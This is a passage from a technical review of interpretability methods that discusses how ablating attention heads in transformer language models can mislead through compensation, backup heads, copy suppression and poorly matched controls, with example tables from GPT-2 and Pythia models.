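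Choosing an ablation method because it separates the heads can make them look more specialised than they are. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a pilot on a small reasoning model with two matched sets of five heads, one of which was associated with reasoning. Mean-ablating either set lowered the score on competition maths from about 60 to about 50. The paper regards the mean ablations it tried as poor at discriminating between groups of heads, and it interprets its zero-ablation results only as evidence of necessity under complete removal. This caution is justified because sets that differ under zero ablation but not under mean ablation may differ only in their constant background output, not in anything they compute about the problem.

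### Unit tests for circuits

*When Circuits Are Too Broad*, a 2026 proposal, sets four tests for a claim about a circuit or feature, modeled on the small tests programmers write that a piece of code must pass. Huang's copying heads can illustrate how the four tests might work.

The effect should survive changes to the prompt that ought to make no difference. For the copying heads, these could be longer lists or commas between the words, which would catch a head that always attends four tokens back. Rivière and Trott similarly inserted words to make phrases like "marinated kind of lamb". Of their two heads in the smallest model, one still attended to "marinated" and the other switched to "of". The second head had mostly been attending to the previous token.

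The effect should also disappear on matched negatives, which look like the target prompts but don't require the function. If the second list contains new words, there is nothing to copy, so removing a copying head should have little effect. Finally, the intervention should do little off-target damage and do better than simple baselines of the same size, such as randomly chosen heads.

The proposal combines off-target damage and baselines in a specificity frontier, a graph of the effect on the target against off-target damage as the intervention gets stronger, for example as a head's output shrinks gradually towards zero. Researchers can then compare two sets of heads at the same level of damage to the target. Huang's GPT-2 result lacks this comparison. Ablating increasingly large groups of random heads until copying fell by 0.412 nats would show whether arithmetic also fell by about 0.273.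 The comparison also avoids the scale problem, because it never subtracts one task's score from the other's.

So far the only evidence for the protocol is a controlled case study and a small pilot on DistilGPT2. In these studies, measuring only the effects on the target hid failures involving particular words and negation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) had already applied statistical hypothesis tests to circuits. Unlike some earlier criteria, these tests don't require a search through possible circuits.

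A very narrow set of components can pass the off-target test too easily. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks, but the neurons differed between examples of the same task. Their circuits of whole heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but not specific to the task. Removing a set chosen on a handful of prompts might leave every other task unaffected only because the set also matters little for most of its own task. Rewriting the target prompts can test for this.

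### The smallest set of measurements

A claim that some heads are specific to a function needs at least these six things:

1. A check that the ablation removes the intended head and nothing else. The code that Huang audited failed this, and its results had almost no relation to the real effects.
2. Intact scores on both tasks, well above chance and below the ceiling, with log-probability reported alongside accuracy. GPT-2's score of zero on sums would have made any set of heads appear to spare arithmetic.
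3. The damage to both tasks on prompts that played no part in choosing the heads, including some in a different format. Otherwise luck or a shortcut such as attending four tokens back could explain the result.
4. The damage to both tasks from many sets of other heads in the same layers, with some sets large enough to hurt the target equally. In GPT-2 small, a contrast of 0.139 nats looked promising, but general disruption could have produced it.
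5. Another set of heads that damages the off-target task more than the chosen heads do. This shows that the off-target task can be damaged, which accuracy on Huang's sums could never show. If the chosen heads also do more damage to the target, it completes the crossed pattern, which doesn't depend on subtracting nats between unlike tasks.
6. A repeat with mean ablation, using means from ordinary text. A head whose removal cuts a feature by 57% with one method and raises it by 7% with another doesn't yet have an established role.

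All of this takes little compute for a small model. Huang's main experiment on GPT-2 small, including every head and all the control draws, took 199 seconds without a GPU.

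## Compensation by other heads and what a spared behaviour means

A head could pass all six of these checks and still contribute to the off-target task. Every dissociation depends on a null result, in which the second behaviour survives the ablation. This result shows only that the model can perform the behaviour without the head, which doesn't rule out that the head has a part in it.

Suppose a head helps the model name capital cities, yet the model still names them after the head is ablated. A parallel head may have been doing the same work all along. A later head may change its output when the first head's contribution is missing, making up for the loss. Or a head that normally suppresses the answer may suppress it less when fewer heads promote it. Researchers call the last two cases self-repair, but not the first, because the term refers to later components changing in a way that offsets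 part of an ablation within the same forward pass.

A researcher can expose self-repair by freezing the later head's output at the value it had in the intact model. Freezing can't expose a parallel head, because that head's output never changed, so the researcher has to ablate both heads together.

### Heads that do the same work

Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters on short stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which the text gives a secret code and later asks for it. Four heads in the first layer stood out during training because their outputs began to vary with the code. Xu zero-ablated them one at a time and then together:

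| First-layer heads ablated | Retrieval accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 1.712 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 1.740 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 1.715 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| All four | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 | 1.802 |

Ablating heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 one at a time lowers accuracy by amounts that add up to 0.37, but ablating them together lowers it by 0.69. Ablating head 3, 6 or 14 alone has little effect, so someone who had run only those three tests would have reported that retrieval was spared. Head 15 attends most to the code, and ablating it alone lowers accuracy by 0.25.

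All four heads are in the same layer, so ablating one can't change the output of another. The heads may carry the same information, or each may add its own share to the correct token's logit, with enough to spare that losing one share rarely changes the answer. Log-probabilities for each ablation would help distinguish these explanations. Under either explanation, ablating one head at a time understates what the heads do.

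The damage is fairly specific. Ablating the four heads raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.117, only slightly more than the 0.096 increase from ablating the four other heads, and that second ablation left retrieval intact.

Wang (2026) gives a larger example in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. Wang computed composition scores for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small and used a clustering algorithm to group the most strongly connected heads. One group of 30 contained all five heads that Wang had identified as induction heads from their attention patterns. Wang then mean-ablated parts of this group while the model read 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Wang measured the induction gain, which is the average loss on the first 128 tokens minus the average loss on the copy. It was 12.40 nats in the intact model.

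| Heads ablated | Number | Gain removed | Gain removed by matched random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head (layer 4, head 11) | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Rest of the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Previous-token head and rest of the group | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The previous-token head seems irrelevant when ablated alone. The other 24 heads do not clearly matter either, because one of their five random controls removed 36.1% of the gain. Yet ablating all 25 removes 72.9%, nearly five times the sum of the separate effects. Judging by the weights, the previous-token head has the strongest connection to the keys of every induction head. Other heads in the group can probably supply similar information, so the induction heads keep working until both sources are gone.

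The induction heads and the remaining 25 show the opposite pattern. Their separate effects add up to 133.7%, well above the 94.7% from ablating everything. A chain would produce this result, because ablating either group would stop the same copying and the sum would count that loss twice. The percentages therefore can't be read as each group's share of the gain. Ablating the five induction heads removes 60.8% of it, but that doesn't mean the other heads account for the remaining 39.2%.

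The induction gain is a difference between two losses, which can mislead, but Wang reports both losses. Ablating the whole group raised the loss on the second block from 0.21 to 11.76 nats, so the model did stop copying. The ablation also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats. Part of that increase may arise because copying also helps the model predict ordinary text. Without a separate off-target task, the result shows that the group is necessary for copying, but not that it is specific to copying.

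In GPT-2-medium, ablating the five strongest induction heads removed only 4.7% of the gain, while ablating the 47-head group that contains them removed 93.4%. If copying had been the off-target task, ablating those five heads would have appeared to spare it.

### Backup heads for finding a name

The best-known case of later heads making up for removed ones is in the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small in 2022 for indirect object identification (IOI), the task with John and Mary.

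A *Case Study* of the circuit describes 26 heads and three main stages. Duplicate-token heads detect that John's name has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this on from the final position, which makes the next stage attend less to John. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. The circuit also includes negative name-movers, which lower the answer's logit, and backup name-movers, whose contribution grows when a researcher ablates the main ones.

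*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that backup heads hid much of the effect of ablating the three main name-movers. The ablation lowered the logit difference between Mary and John only from 2.57 to 2.29, which would suggest that the heads that write the answer account for about a tenth of the model's preference for it. But the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 at the same time. Freezing those eight heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Without this compensation, ablating the name-movers therefore lowers the logit difference by about 0.85, three times the drop in the simple ablation.

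They also propose a way to find backups without knowing them in advance. For a set S of heads that the researcher has chosen to remove, they give every other head u the score

growth(u) = E(u | S) − E(u)

E(u) is the size of the change in the logits when u is ablated in the intact model, and E(u | S) is the size when S has already been ablated. Size here is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. A backup head scores high, while an important head scores zero if its importance doesn't depend on S.

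This ranking placed a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ranking heads by their effect in the intact model and 50% for guessing. Gong and colleagues prove that ranking by effect in the intact model can fail completely, because a backup that contributes nothing until other heads are missing can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in every single-head measurement of that model.

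A backup's growth might reflect disruption of any kind rather than the loss of the name-movers. A control test used the 16 sets of three heads, out of 5,000 random sets, that best matched the name-movers in depth and in the damage from ablating them. When these sets were removed instead, the ranking did no better than guessing (40%), so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads.

The method is less reliable elsewhere. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the average rank correlation between a head's growth score and the repair it carried out was only 0.12, though the correlation was positive in 11 of them. High growth is a good reason to include a head in a joint ablation, but low growth is weak evidence that a head isn't a backup.

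### Whether a backup switches on

Work on self-repair soon moved beyond IOI, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) recounts. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found that later layers in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, compensate for the loss of earlier ones, which they called the Hydra effect. They also found late MLP blocks that suppress the leading token. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to normalisation and part to a few neurons that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

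Normalisation can produce apparent repair even if no other head changes what it does. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its logits, so if an ablation removes a large vector, the rescaling enlarges whatever is left, including other heads' contributions. This effect seems to be small in the newer experiments. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors at their original values, the IOI backup heads kept about 80% of their growth. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to rescaling.

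They argue that most of the rest does have one explanation: the compensating components were already opposing the ablated one before anyone removed it. They tested this on a task in which four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Instead of ablating these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues moved their activation in steps from its value on one statement to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much later components contributed to the correct verdict:

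E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the amount of the original signal that remains. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway between the two statements, and −1 when the signal is fully reversed. "Own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the signal falls.

Ahmad and colleagues found that components changed in a straight line as λ varied, whereas a component that switched on only past a threshold would stay level at first and then rise. Of 81 neurons and other small parts of heads and MLP blocks, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted two intermediate values with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the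 same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

The IOI backup measurements are compatible with this. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were not fully inactive, and their response grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name-movers. However, the evidence for a single explanation comes mostly from one task. Ahmad and colleagues also chose their components because they were linked to words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may be less common among other components.

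If self-repair is proportional to how far a head is turned down, a gentler intervention won't avoid it. Halving a head's output would trigger about half of the compensation, and the same share of the head's contribution would stay hidden as when the head is removed entirely.

### A suppressor with less to suppress

Copy suppression is one way a component can counteract others. In 2023 McDougall and colleagues described heads in GPT-2 small that do the reverse of an induction head. When earlier layers are about to predict a word that already appears in the text, such a head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. The head's weights map the attended word to a vector that points away from the direction that would promote it.

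In an invented example, head A raises Mary's logit by 3, other heads raise it by 2, and a suppressing head then removes 40% of the total, leaving a net rise of 3. With A ablated, the suppressing head removes 0.8 of the remaining 2, leaving 1.2. Ablating A therefore lowers the logit by only 1.8, although A contributed 3. The drop is smaller because the suppressing head removes less, even though no other head has increased its contribution.

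In this simple case, suppression shrinks the damage from every earlier head by the same 40%. It can't change which of two such heads does more damage to a task, so it can't create or remove a crossed pattern when the readout is a logit. It is a bigger problem for single dissociations, because it can shrink a moderate effect on the spared task until it looks like no effect.

Real models can combine copy suppression with backup heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier text) one at a time. The backup heads' response grew with each removal, while copy suppression weakened and had almost vanished by the tenth. A second experiment removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. Copy suppression still weakened, but the backup heads hardly responded.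 This suggests that suppressing heads respond directly to the retrieval heads' output, while backup heads respond to changes that reach them by other routes. The share of self-repair that comes from copy suppression can therefore vary even within one model, depending on how many heads are missing.

Ablating the suppressing heads makes the model repeat earlier words where repetition is wrong but barely changes its general performance, according to a *Case Study* of copy suppression. As with the paraphrases that Feucht and colleagues found, the kind of error is evidence of specificity even without a second task. If the heads suppress copying, removing them should cause too much of it, whereas removing a head that helps with copying should cause less.

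The *Case Study* regards this as close to a double dissociation, partly because ablating induction heads has the opposite effect, reducing copying. But as in Dunn and Kirsner's objection, a single tendency to copy could produce both results, so they are evidence that the ablations have opposite effects, not that the heads support separate abilities.

The *Case Study*'s table also lacks a comparison with random heads. This comparison matters because repetition can be a symptom of general damage, as it was when Bair and colleagues ablated Llama's all-purpose head. Too much copying is distinctive only if ablating other heads of similar importance doesn't cause it.

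### When joint ablation removes a dissociation

Parallel heads and backups can even create a double dissociation between heads that serve the same two tasks, as in Chater's example of the injured hand and legs. Suppose a model gets 85% on both repeating surnames and recalling capitals, and both tasks need the work of heads A and B. On capitals, head P can also do A's work. On surnames, head Q can also do B's. The invented figures are losses in percentage points:

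| Ablated | Surnames | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 65 |
| P | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| A and P | 71 | 68 |
| B and Q | 73 | 70 |

The first two rows show a clean double dissociation. A seems to serve surnames, B seems to serve capitals, and P and Q seem to do nothing. The dissociation disappears in the last two rows, where ablating B and Q does slightly more damage than ablating A and P on both tasks. There is no crossover, and each pair is necessary for both tasks.

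The result also needs a control, because ablating enough heads will break any task. Ablating A together with other heads from P's layer should leave performance on capitals nearly intact. If it doesn't, the 68-point drop may come from the number of heads ablated rather than from the loss of P.

Even with that control, the table can't show which head normally does the work. The joint loss on capitals exceeds the separate losses by

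68 − 2 − 1 = 65 points

and this excess is the same whether P is a backup for A or A is a backup for P. If A contributes to capitals only when P is missing, the original conclusion was right about the intact model and wrong only about what A can do.

The heads' layers can help settle this. If P is in A's layer or an earlier one, its output can't depend on A, so ablating A leaves it unchanged. If P is in a later layer, the researcher can ablate A while holding P's output at its value in the intact model. A large drop in performance on capitals would show that P had to change its output to preserve the task. If performance holds, P was already supplying enough. To test whether A was also contributing, the researcher would measure A's direct effect on the logits in the intact model, as Gong and colleagues did for the backups.

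### What ablating sets solves and what it costs

Ablating a set of heads also removes the parallel heads and backups within that set, so a task that survives is much better evidence that those heads don't contribute to it than if only one had been ablated. However, the conclusion applies only to the set as a whole. In GPT-2 small, the 30-head group includes induction heads, a previous-token head and 24 others, and we can't tell from the 94.7% loss what any one of them does.

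Ablating large sets of heads also causes general damage. The corresponding group in GPT-2-large contains 184 of the model's 720 heads. Ablating it removed more than 100% of the induction gain, so the repeated block became harder to predict than the first. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which divides the typical probability of the right token by about 120. Almost any off-target task would fail in a model this badly damaged, whether or not the ablated heads normally contribute to that task.

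Matched controls also become harder to find. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 443 of 1,024 heads and takes up more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so no set of heads outside the group can match its count in every layer. Wang filled the gaps with heads from the group itself. As a result, 222 of the 443 control heads were also in the group, and this control removed 90.5% of the gain, compared with 97.1% for the group. A second control, which used only heads from outside the group and ignored their layers, removed 2.9%. The first control shares too many heads with the group to be a fair comparison, and the second can't rule out that heads in the layers where the group is concentrated matter more, whatever their function.

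Smaller sets avoid much of this, but the researcher has to choose them, and searching through GPT-2 small's 487,344 possible sets of three heads would bring back the risk of a chance result. Choosing heads by growth score takes less computation. After ablating A, the researcher measures how much more each remaining head matters for the spared task than it did before, which takes two ablations per head, and adds only the few heads with the highest growth to the ablated set. Testing this enlarged set on new prompts, against A combined with random heads from the same layers, would show whether the task survived only because of those few heads.
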